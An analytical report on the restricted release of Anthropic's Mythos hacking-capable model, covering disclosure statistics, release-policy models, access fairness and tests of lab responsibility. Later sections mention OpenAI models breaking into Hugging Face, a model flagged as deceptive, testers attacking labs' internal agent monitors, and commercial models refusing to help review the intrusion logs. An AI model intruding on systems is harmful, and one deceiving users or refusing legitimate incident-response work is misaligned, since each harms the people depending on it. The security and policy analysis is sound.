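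The method, called difference-in-differences, works like the earlier example of banks and clothing retailers, except that Mosk compared proportional growth. If firms with access published 3 times as many flaws as before, while other firms published 1.5 times as many, access would have doubled the first group's output, since 3 divided by 1.5 is 2.

Mosk compared the six months before the launch with the six months after it. Firms with access to Mythos published about 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have if their counts had grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms' (a difference of 0.784 on a logarithmic scale). For a firm that had published 29 flaws a month, that is about 36 more a month. High-impact flaws, which let an attacker do the most damage, rose to about 2.5 times the expected number.

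The headline figure is conservative. The 13 firms' raw average rose from 29 flaws a month to 116, largely because of Google and Microsoft. Mosk's main method weights every firm equally, so JPMorganChase, which publishes no flaws, counts as much as Google. A method that gives more weight to firms with many flaws shows a roughly threefold increase.

Mosk also tested a false launch date one year earlier and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the firms with access were already growing faster before the launch. Leaving out any one firm changed the estimate only modestly.

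The flaws seem to be new discoveries rather than old ones that firms already knew about but had not published. The typical time between reserving a public reference number for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. The number of published flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about four per firm each month to 32 after the launch.

The firms with Mythos didn't become slower to release fixes compared with other companies. Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that tells software companies about security flaws found by outsiders and notes when the companies release a fix. He could rule out a relative slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Versions of Linux that include the firms' software also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day.

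These measurements leave out unpublished flaws. The 13 firms together published about 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious ones at its partners after one month. The second figure covers more companies, and some flaws in a company's own online service never get a public record. Even so, there is probably a large backlog, and Mosk thinks firms may now be limited by their ability to fix flaws.

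### What happened to attacks?

Mosk checked two catalogues of flaws that attackers have used to see whether the extra disclosures had helped them. He found that the proportion of flaws exploited fell.

| Comparison group | Exploited within one month | Exploited within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | Down 0.8 points, from 1.7% (could be chance) |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | Down 0.6 points, from 1.6% (could be chance) | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |

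The number of exploited flaws didn't change detectably, even though the proportion of published flaws that were exploited fell. If firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them, the proportion is 1.4 percent. If firms then publish another 1,000 that nobody attacks, it falls to 0.7 percent, but attackers are still using 14 flaws and the people they target are no safer. Mosk accepts that the fall in his data reflects this kind of dilution, and he treats even that fall as only suggestive.

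The best reason for optimism is that the number of attacks apparently didn't grow along with the number of published flaws. The new flaws looked dangerous enough that it should have. A public scoring system that predicts how likely attackers are to use each flaw rated them about as highly as the old ones. Attacks may not have grown because the firms found these flaws before attackers did, or because attackers already had as many flaws as they could work on.

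If Glasswing is protecting people, there should eventually be fewer zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already using when the software's maker announces them. The firms with access had about four a month, and the number didn't clearly fall. Mosk points out that before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September. With so few each month, even a large improvement would be hard to detect so soon. He also can't rule out a moderate rise.

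### Where the outside researchers went

Big software companies pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws. After the launch, these outsiders were competing with company teams that had access to Mythos, while they had none. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it than the pattern among other researchers would predict. Such a researcher also reported about two and a half times as many flaws as predicted in other non-Chinese companies' code, and was no more likely to stop work.

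The change per person was tiny, because most outside researchers rarely find anything. Those who had done most of their work on the 13 firms' code each found about one fewer flaw every two years, on average. They had also begun working less on that code in 2025, so Mythos may not explain the whole drop.

If the pattern is real, restricting Mythos had the useful side effect of drawing more attention from human researchers to companies left out of Glasswing. The effect could be temporary, because a general release would give those researchers the model too and might bring them back to the Glasswing companies.

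Reports from other outsiders about the 13 firms' code tripled, from about 18 per firm each month to 54, and most came from people who had no credited finds in 2024. These reports account for more of the overall rise than those from the firms' own teams. Some of the outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing members, but reports from individuals with no listed employer also tripled, and those people probably used AI tools that anyone could buy.

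### How much of the increase was due to Mythos?

Anthropic chose partners whose software much of the world depends on. These companies also have money, large security teams and early access to other AI products, so they might have improved their security more than Chinese router makers did in 2026 even without Mythos.

Mosk tested one version of this worry. Chinese firms also couldn't use Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so some of the apparent effect of Mythos might belong to Opus. Adjusting for this lowered the Mythos estimate from 0.784 to 0.486, or from about 2.2 times as many flaws to about 1.6 times. The adjustment may be too large, because it counts March's increase as part of the Opus effect even though partners were already using Mythos that month.

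The adjustment doesn't solve a similar problem with the months after the launch. American companies could buy GPT-5.5 throughout that period and Fable 5 once it went on general sale on 9 June, but Chinese companies could buy neither. The largest increases came after 2 June, so the later part of Mosk's estimate may measure access to American AI in general as much as access to Mythos.

The firms with access published only about 40 percent more flaws than expected when compared with 26 large companies outside China that weren't in Glasswing at the launch. These 26 companies are a better match for this purpose because they could buy Opus and GPT-5.5. But Mosk had to stop the comparison at the end of May, just two months after the launch, because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June. The effect was still growing then, so 40 percent could be too low for the full six months.

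China's disclosure rules could also distort the comparison. Chinese companies must report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and the law limits what they and researchers can share abroad. Mosk compares growth rather than levels, so a rule that stayed the same wouldn't affect his results, but a stricter one introduced in April would have. He found no sign of a stricter rule. Chinese companies published more of their own flaws after the launch, and the number of independent researchers credited with finding flaws in Chinese products rose. He couldn't check for flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

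Together, these checks suggest that access to Mythos raised disclosures by between 40 percent and a little over 100 percent. Even a 40 percent increase would mean many more disclosed flaws at companies of this size.

### Patches that arrive too late

A software fix protects only the customers who install it. Mosk could see when companies released fixes but not when customers installed them, so his study doesn't measure how much safer the world's computers are.

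Delays in installing software patches are becoming more dangerous. The newsletter article *The Day After Mythos* describes a test in which Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview the notes that accompany patches and asked it to work out how to attack the unpatched versions. The model produced eight working exploits within 12 hours, six of them in the first six hours. Anthropic thought one person could now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars.

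During Mosk's study, most attackers presumably had nothing as good as Mythos. Once they have a model that good, every extra patch will also give them another flaw to exploit on computers whose owners are slow to update, so his finding that extra disclosures didn't lead to extra attacks may no longer hold. Anthropic's backlog of unpatched flaws may also become more dangerous. By Epoch's estimate, a downloadable model as good as Mythos was due by early November, when about 4,460 of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

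### Uninvited users

The restriction didn't keep everyone out. *The Day After Mythos* says that a private group of AI researchers and enthusiasts on the chat service Discord used Mythos Preview in early April, after using earlier leaks to work out where to send their requests. Bloomberg reported that what appears to be the same group also used a contractor's login.

There is no public evidence that these people attacked anybody. But if hobbyists could get in by guessing an address and borrowing a login, a foreign intelligence service might have done the same, and it would have had good reason to hide it.

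Some invited users may also have wanted to use Mythos for attacks. The same article mentions reports, shortly before the release of Fable, that the US National Security Agency was preparing to use Mythos in offensive operations. Glasswing's terms limited partners to defence, but an agency that finds a flaw it can use against a foreign government has a reason not to tell the software's maker. If the reports are right, the agency could have left open some flaws that a company with the same model would have closed.

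### What would a general release have done?

Mosk measured the value of having Mythos while others didn't, but not the value of the restriction itself. That would require comparing what happened in 2026 with what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April, which nobody can observe.

A general release would have helped more defenders. In June, Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members after the second group of partners joined, at most 0.1% of that number. The programme's benefits extended beyond its members because billions of people use their software, but it did not help a hospital secure its own badly written booking system.

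A general release would also have given attackers the model before the big companies had found their worst flaws. The closest test is the sale of GPT-5.5, which Epoch notes didn't lead to a catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 was clearly worse than Mythos at building exploits, and its public version had filters. Whether the early months of protection are worth more than wider access depends on how quickly attackers and defenders would use the model, and Mosk's study couldn't observe attackers using Mythos.

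Home routers show how hard that is to judge. Two Chinese companies, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for nearly half of the flaws in Mosk's Chinese group, and criminals combine hacked routers like theirs into large networks to launch further attacks. Anthropic's rules kept Mythos from both companies. If anyone could have bought it in April, criminals and Tenda's engineers could both have used it to search the company's routers for flaws.

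## When is the best release policy for a lab the wrong one for the public?

A lab's best policy can be the wrong one for the public when other people get most of the benefit of a release or suffer most of the harm. The lab may then restrict a model that the public would be better off having, or release one that the public would be better off without.

### Who has to wait?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Daniel Commey, 2026) compares four release policies mathematically. Under controlled access, the lab keeps the model on its own computers and limits who can use it. Under a defender-first window, the lab gives the model to selected defenders and publishes the weights later. Under the other two policies, the lab publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards that a skilled user can remove or with very few safeguards.

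These policies affect three groups. If a lab withholds a model, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through a middleman or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic attackers don't go to that trouble, so there are more of them when a powerful model is easy to get. Defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect software, and a lot of them have little money.

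Withholding a model delays only the people who have no substitute for it. If a foreign intelligence agency already has something as good as Claude Mythos, Anthropic can't slow the agency down by refusing to sell it Mythos, but a hospital that Anthropic turns away still has to wait.

In Commey's main example, a sophisticated attacker takes 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute and a defender takes 1.43 years. He assumes that the chance of getting one stays constant over time, so after a year the attacker has a 61 percent chance of having one and the defender 50 percent. Publishing the weights at the start would have raised both to 100 percent, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender, so restriction was holding the defender back more.

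This doesn't show that the lab should publish. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so they gain nearly the full 100 points. The comparison between the other two groups can also be reversed. In another of Commey's examples, where defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers do, publishing gives attackers 3.7 times as much new access as it gives defenders. Even if attackers find substitutes faster, they may gain more from a release because the model is more useful for attacking than for defending.

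In April 2026, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so even sophisticated attackers probably had nothing as good, unless they had stolen it. Restricting access could delay all of them at first, but fewer as other models caught up. Epoch AI estimated that a comparable downloadable model would arrive by early November. The case for keeping Mythos from ordinary defenders has therefore weakened since April.

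Safeguards can delay defenders too. After an OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted AI to help it review more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. According to Commey, it first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It completed the review on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI had been running the intruding model with reduced safeguards, so for a while the attacking side had fewer restrictions than the investigators. Commey notes that this doesn't show that publishing more weights would have prevented the break-in.

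### What the lab leaves out

In Commey's account, a purely private lab tries to maximise its profit minus the share of the harm it bears, perhaps through lawsuits or lost customers. Society's score is the benefit to the public minus all of the harm and any one-off loss from an irreversible step, such as publishing weights.

The table gives two invented cases in which a lab bears a tenth of the harm its model causes. Both leave out the one-off losses.

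| | Profit | Public benefit | Harm | Lab's score | Society's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one: restrict | 10 | 5 | 4 | 9.6 | 1 |
| Case one: release | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5.8 | 7 |
| Case two: restrict | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5.8 | 3 |
| Case two: release | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9.2 | 1 |

In case one, the lab restricts the model and society loses 6 points. Restriction causes more harm than release here, which can happen when serious attackers already have a substitute and many defenders don't. The lab still benefits, because it earns 4 more in profit and loses only 0.2 from the extra harm. Restriction protects its subscription revenue, its hold on customers and its access to data about how they use the model, and Commey notes that these gains remain even if restriction no longer improves security.

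In case two, the lab releases the model and society loses 2 points. Commey suggests that a release might benefit the lab so much because, for example, it attracts users, sets a technical standard or makes a competitor's product cheap, while the victims of misuse suffer losses that the lab doesn't insure. He cites Meta, which argued that its open Llama models were good for developers and acknowledged that their wide use was also good for Meta. A lab that rushes out a hosted model to beat a rival can also leave society worse off.

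Making labs pay for harm would fix only the second case. If the lab bore more than two-thirds of the harm, it would choose restriction there, as society would prefer. In the first case, it would still wrongly choose restriction even if it paid for all the harm, scoring 6 for restriction and 4 for release, because it ignores the benefits to other people. A government could persuade it to release the model by paying it 4, and the public would gain 6 in return, but a subsidy for publishing hacking tools would be hard to explain to voters.

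Commey leaves the lab's profit out of society's score. If it were included, release would still score higher in case one, and would also beat restriction in case two, by 11 to 9. Counting all of the profit is probably too generous, since rivals would otherwise have earned some of it. But the result in case two depends on how much is counted, so anyone who accuses a lab of releasing too much should say how they treated its profits.

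Anthropic's restriction in April doesn't look much like case one. The company had several commercial reasons to hold Mythos back, but at that point the restriction also kept a new ability from nearly every attacker, so it was probably in the public's interest too. Case one fits better by the autumn, for organisations that still couldn't get the model while attackers' alternatives were improving.

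Z.ai, which makes GLM, is a better candidate for case two. It published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can turn Firefox's security fixes into working exploits, and it will suffer very little of the harm if criminals use the model. But Hugging Face relied on an earlier GLM model when hosted models refused to help, so the public benefit of these releases isn't small either.

### How long a head start do defenders need?

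A defender needs a head start because fixing a flaw takes more steps than exploiting it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race in which each side gets one attempt a week at its next step. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find it and then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take another nine weeks to install the patch, a figure based on the average time software companies need to fix flaws.

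The average wait for each step is one week divided by the weekly chance of success. Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance that an attacker with Mythos Preview finds a flaw at 31 percent, and the chance of writing an exploit at 26 percent, so the two steps take about 7 weeks. The defender's steps take about 10 weeks. If both sides get Mythos on the same day, the attacker usually wins. If the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's steps take nearly 12 weeks, which gives the defender a slight edge.

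For the same reason, the defender gains little when both sides get the same better model. In their calculations, as both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender is hardly better off.

Landolt and colleagues find that the best head start for Mythos would have been 24 weeks if defenders have two flaws to deal with. This makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than a public release would. With only one flaw, 12 weeks is best. The result also depends on how much the delay costs the lab, which the researchers had to assume. They got the weekly probabilities by asking five AI "experts", all running on GPT-5.1, to estimate them from published test results. They don't present 24 weeks as a precise recommendation.

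They assume that attackers can't get the better model until the lab releases it. Commey drops that assumption, so in his version the defender has to finish before the window closes and before a sophisticated attacker finds a substitute. The chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years.

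Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 a year for defenders and 0.95 a year for attackers. Claude Fable 5 launched 63 days, or 0.173 years, after Mythos Preview was announced. The first part of the formula, 2.5 divided by 3.45, is the 72 percent chance that the defender would beat the attacker if the window never closed. The second part is the 45 percent chance that at least one of them finishes within 63 days. Multiplying the two gives a defender about a 33 percent chance of putting protection in place in time.

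Most failures happen because the 63-day window closes before either side has finished, which has a 55 percent chance of occurring. There is a 12 percent chance that the attacker finds a substitute first.

These figures apply to a lab that publishes the whole model after 63 days, which Anthropic didn't do. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld the hacking ability from Fable. Fable also runs on computers that Anthropic controls, whereas Commey's window ends when anyone can download the model's weights. Defenders' head start on hacking therefore continued after 9 June, and a defender's chance of finishing in time would have kept rising towards 72 percent.

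The rates are guesses, but the two papers roughly agree on how long defenders take. At Commey's rate, a defender takes 21 weeks on average to put protection in place. The steps in Landolt and colleagues' race add up to about 19 weeks, including the time users take to install the patch. Neither paper measured the organisations that had Mythos. Mosk did, but couldn't see when those organisations' customers installed the fixes.

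With such a short window, helping defenders work faster does much more good than slowing attackers down. If defenders worked twice as fast, their chance of finishing within 63 days would rise from 33 percent to 54 percent. If attackers took twice as long to find a substitute, it would rise only to 34 percent. A lab that wants to protect people should therefore put a lot of its effort into getting patches written and installed, even though guarding the model does more for its own business.

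In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in Claude credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, partly to patch known flaws, according to SecurityWeek. Credits pay for AI, but the main shortage has been people with time to review patches. Anthropic's earlier $4 million in donations could go toward wages.

Landolt and colleagues note that the window a lab chooses may be too short for the public, because the lab weighs its own cost of waiting against the benefit to defenders. That follows from their assumption that the lab cares about defenders and loses money every week it withholds the model. A lab that earns money or saves scarce chips by restricting access would lose less by waiting and might make the window too long. Anthropic's cost of waiting was probably low for the first two months of Mythos, when it was short of chips.

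### Which policy comes out best?

Commey ran his model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions about thirteen inputs, such as how fast attackers find substitutes and how useful it is to have many independent defenders. For each combination, he worked out which of the four policies was best for society.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best | When it tends to be best |
|---|---|---|
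| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate opportunistic misuse |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | Higher misuse, but wide access is still valuable |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | Severe misuse, and attackers slow to find substitutes |
| Open weights with few safeguards | 6.8% | Very little misuse |

The 43.6 percent in the first row is a share of the combinations Commey tested, not the probability that labs should publish their weights with safeguards. He chose a range for each input and spread his combinations across those ranges, without estimating which combinations were likely to be true. Different ranges could produce a different percentage, and evidence about the actual inputs could make some combinations more likely than others.

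The results depend heavily on how wide the ranges are. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of combinations when Commey narrowed all the ranges and in 32.3 percent when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent.

The shares are more useful for showing which facts matter. Controlled access was best in 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when it was in the highest quarter. So a lab that defends a restriction should have some idea of how many more people would misuse the model if it were easy to get. The value of wide access matters about as much. The share for controlled access fell from 31.5 percent to 6.5 percent as Commey raised the public benefits of the more open policies.

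Under the assumptions he chose as a baseline, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years. He warns against taking this as advice because it beat immediate release with safeguards by only a small margin, and its length was close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

Fable 5 doesn't fit any of the four policies well. Anyone can buy it, as with open weights, but Anthropic can watch how people use it and switch it off, as with controlled access. The 43.6 percent therefore doesn't support either a general release with filters or publishing the model's weights. Commey's argument about substitutes applies to both kinds of release.

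### Who gets left out?

Commey's calculations treat the defenders with access as a quantity, but a lab that restricts a model must choose which organisations get it. Anthropic's first group of about 50 organisations consisted mainly of large technology companies and security firms, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to 15 countries* (2026).

German officials objected that access was largely confined to American companies. Two weeks after the launch, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). His colleague Michael Theurer, who supervises banks, said that European banks needed Mythos to protect themselves. At the time, only some American banks had it (Reuters, *EU should seek access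 to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026).

Nagel and Theurer made separate points. A European bank without Mythos might lose business to an American one that can advertise better security, which is a matter of fair competition. It might also lose its customers' money to thieves, which is a matter of public safety even if no competitor gains. Anthropic's June expansion to more than 15 countries helped with both problems, but it did little for banks still waiting for access.

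A lab that chooses who gets access by size can easily overlook small maintainers. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any of the organisations in its June expansion could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack might affect more than 100 million people. Both statements are about how much damage an attack could do, but the benefit of giving an organisation access depends on how much damage that access would prevent.

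The biggest organisations aren't always the best choice for access to Mythos. Suppose, using invented figures, that it would lower the chance of a disastrous attack on a well-defended bank with 100 million customers from 4 percent to 3. That would spare a million people on average. Suppose it would also lower the chance from 20 percent to 10 for each of twenty badly defended suppliers of hospital software, with 2 million patients each. Giving it to the suppliers would spare 4 million people on average, even though each supplier is far below a 100-million threshold. However, vetting twenty small companies takes more work than vetting one bank.

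Anthropic's separate offer of free Claude subscriptions for open-source maintainers shows how a company might deal with this. According to Willison (2026), maintainers qualify if their project has at least 5,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub or a million monthly downloads from npm, a library of shared code. Anthropic also invites anyone who maintains "something the ecosystem quietly depends on" to apply. The offer doesn't include Mythos and is open only to people in places where Claude is available. But it has a published threshold and a way for important smaller projects to apply, neither of which Glasswing had when it began.

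Glasswing's defenders can reply that it was partly meant for such people. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* points out that advanced security tools used to be a luxury for organisations with large budgets, and says that maintainers shouldn't have to do without them. Smaller companies could also become partners. Oxide, a computer maker that publishes the source code of everything it writes, joined and is using Mythos 5 to check its own software.

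Independent researchers may have the weakest position, because they often have no important product of their own to protect and look for flaws in other people's code, as criminals do. Fable's filters affect them as well. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable had passed his routine defensive work, including incident response, to the weaker model. One person's experience can't show how common this is, but Anthropic admitted at launch that the filters would catch harmless requests.

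The research firm Forrester thought that approval requirements and high prices had widened the gap between security's haves and have-nots (*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*). It was right about approval, but price was a smaller obstacle by then because Mythos 5 cost the same per token as Fable. An organisation that could afford Fable could also afford Mythos, but it still needed Anthropic's approval.

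In August Anthropic began running its Claude Security product on Mythos 5, which let it help more defenders without giving them the model (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers submit their code and get back a list of flaws. A criminal can't use this to plan a whole attack, and a small company doesn't need an expert to run the model. But customers can scan only code they own, so the product doesn't help a researcher who wants to examine somebody else's router.

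### Should a company be choosing?

The best argument for letting a lab choose who gets access is speed. Anthropic had about 50 organisations using Mythos within weeks of announcing it. A public body would first have needed legal powers, then criteria, then staff to read the applications. By Commey's reasoning, a head start loses its value during such a delay.

A lab also knows more about its model than anyone else does. It has seen the tests, and it can see how customers use the model, which partners are finding flaws and which have barely started. Because it runs the model itself, it can also withdraw access quickly, which nobody can do once the weights are published. When the American government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in June, Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing both models for everyone.

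But the lab is choosing among its own customers, investors and competitors. Amazon, a Glasswing launch partner, was also a large investor in Anthropic. It runs a large part of the internet, so a neutral official would probably have picked it too. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic chose it for that reason or because of the investment. A rejected company can't tell whether commercial ties played a part either, and in April it had no published criteria to compare itself with and nobody independent to appeal to.

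Some of these choices are close to foreign policy. A company that decides which countries' power grids get protection first also decides which populations stay exposed longer, and those people have no say in how the company is run. It may also have to judge whether a friendly government is still friendly, which is difficult even for diplomats. OpenAI made a similar choice when it initially limited GPT-Rosalind to approved American businesses.

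Officials didn't do obviously better in 2026. That spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House cited security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The government was using Mythos itself, so it had a reason of its own to worry about sharing capacity.

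The June order then sorted users by nationality, regardless of how they used the models. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some early testers, including the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. It is hard to think of a safety reason for cutting off an agency whose job is to protect an allied continent's networks.

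Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). More than 100 American companies and institutions got access, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). For a time the government was in effect deciding who could have the model, and foreign organisations were worse off than when Anthropic had decided.

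That is an argument against improvised orders more than against public rules. Anthropic said in its response that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June letter fell short of that standard because it gave no details of the security concern. But a power to block releases deals only with labs that release too much, and would not help a European bank or a volunteer maintainer whom a lab has kept waiting too long.

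Rules for that problem could leave the vetting to the lab, which is better at it, but regulate how the lab does it. A law might require any lab that sells a model only to chosen organisations to publish its criteria, accept applications from anyone, explain refusals and allow appeals to someone it doesn't employ. Anthropic did part of this in October, when it opened a tiered programme that security professionals can apply to join. To keep the advantage of speed, the law could let a lab start with partners it chooses and give it, say, 60 days to open applications.

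Such a law would also have to say when a restriction ends. Commey suggests tying a defender-first window to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date. He would reopen the decision after any important change, such as a foreign lab publishing comparable weights or the chosen defenders failing to deploy the fixes they promised. A lab that profits from restriction has little reason to start that review, so somebody else would need the power to demand it.

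Public money could help some of the defenders that a lab has no commercial reason to serve. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house run with private companies. It checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. It was already taking reports, but the announcement included no figures on how many flaws had been fixed. A small water company that will never get through a lab's vetting could still benefit if someone there has time to install the patch.

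## How can outsiders test a lab's claim that it is acting responsibly?

Outsiders can test a lab's claim that it is acting responsibly without knowing what its executives believe. They can look at what the lab restricted, who still had access to it and how the lab's own staff used it. The newest case is the hardest to test because Anthropic and OpenAI announced a danger on 5 December 2026 but withheld nearly all the evidence for it.

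### The cryptography findings

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online data private and proves who sent it. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They didn't name any algorithms, and they aren't publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

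The companies said the weaknesses had always existed and weren't an immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which can withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), had already announced on 2 December that "American SI companies" (SI, or Super Intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI) had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and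 OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be consistent, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a working attack exists. That risk matters more to an agency whose secrets must last for decades than to an online shopper.

The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The public therefore has more than the two companies' word, but still has no evidence to examine.

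Anthropic publishes some such findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a scheme for signing documents digitally. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. A careful lab would publish those findings and withhold the December ones, but a lab that only wanted credit for its discoveries would also have published in July.

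### Six questions to ask

Outsiders can check whether independent testers confirmed the danger a lab describes, since the lab doesn't control what an honest tester finds. They can also check whether those testers are willing to disappoint the lab. METR, the independent evaluator that later studied Anthropic's pace of research, has shown that it is willing. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and wrote that it did not "adequately" support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

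One test is whether restraint cost the lab money. As the example of 100 labs showed, an expensive restriction is much better evidence of care than a profitable one. But the net cost is hard to calculate. If a lab gives up $10 million in sales but uses the freed chips to earn $12 million elsewhere, it has made $2 million by being cautious. Outsiders can roughly estimate the lost sales from published prices, but usually only the lab knows what else it did with the chips.

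A limit should also fit the risk that the lab describes. Every filter makes mistakes, and outsiders can learn from what it wrongly blocks. If a filter against hacking also blocks a chemist, the lab loses a sale and has a reason to correct the error. But if the filter blocks harmless work that competes with the lab, the lab benefits from the error and has less reason to correct it.

A lab that chooses recipients by need will often pick the same ones as a lab that chooses by ability to pay. Microsoft, for example, maintains software that billions of people use and can afford any model on the market. Outsiders can learn more from how a lab treats applicants who have only the need or only the money. A volunteer who maintains an encryption library needs the model but can't pay for it. A hedge fund that writes software only for itself can pay, but giving it access protects few other people. If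 the lab accepts the volunteer and rejects the fund, it is choosing by need.

The claim is also easier to test if the lab says beforehand what would end the restriction, because outsiders can then check whether it keeps its word. Suppose a lab promises to release a model once its partners have patched 90 percent of the serious flaws they found. If they reach 90 percent while the lab is still charging a high price for restricted access, it has to give up that price. If a rival launches when they have patched only 60 percent, the lab has to wait and lose customers. A lab that never named a condition can do whatever is most profitable in both situations and describe it as caution.

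Finally, a lab should take similar care over its own use of the model. The precautions can differ, because a company can reasonably trust its own security engineers with a hacking tool it won't sell to strangers. But when the danger comes from the model itself, or from AI research moving too fast, withholding the model from customers removes only part of the danger. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while the company was using them internally. OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

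METR has tested some of these internal precautions at both companies. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company, and METR published the results in March. In October it published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's systems, which it ran with someone from Redwood Research. METR reports that the testers found new vulnerabilities both times.

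### Five decisions compared

The table applies these questions to five decisions. "Unknown" means that the public evidence doesn't give an answer.

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | Fable 5's limit on AI development | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cryptography findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did independent testers confirm the danger? | No, and OpenAI later found little misuse | Yes, for hacking | Partly. METR found that AI speeds up AI research, but nobody tested whether that makes rivals dangerous | Unknown | Partly. British officials called the discovery valid |
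| Did restraint cost the lab anything? | Researchers' goodwill, but little money | Some sales, though it saved scarce chips | Little, apart from the backlash | Perhaps a month of sales of an upgrade | Scientific credit for now. Money unknown |
| Did the limit fit the stated risk? | Partly. It also stopped researchers checking the model | Partly. Until June it also blocked harmless work | No. It treated careful and careless rivals alike | Yes. A deceptive model is a risk with any customer | Yes, as far as outsiders can tell |
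| Who received it, and why? | Four university groups, for research | Mixed. Makers of important software, mostly large companies | No exemption for outside developers | No customers | The US government. Full list unknown |
| Did the lab state an end condition and keep it? | Partly. It promised a public update after six months and gave one | No measurable condition | No | Unknown | No |
| Did it take similar care internally? | Unknown | Partly. A 24-hour review came before staff use | No. Its own researchers kept the full model | Unknown | Promised but unverified |

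Fable 5's limit on AI development does worst on these tests. It fits the stated risk poorly, it has no exemptions, and Anthropic itself uses the model without it. Each of these faults helped Anthropic against competitors. Bad luck in the design might explain one of them, but all three together are harder to excuse.

Mythos Preview's claim of danger is the best supported of the five, largely thanks to government testers. The weakest point is the condition for ending the restriction. Anthropic said that models of this class needed better safeguards before a general release, but it didn't say how good those safeguards had to be. When Fable 5 went on sale, outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the company had met its standard or lowered it.

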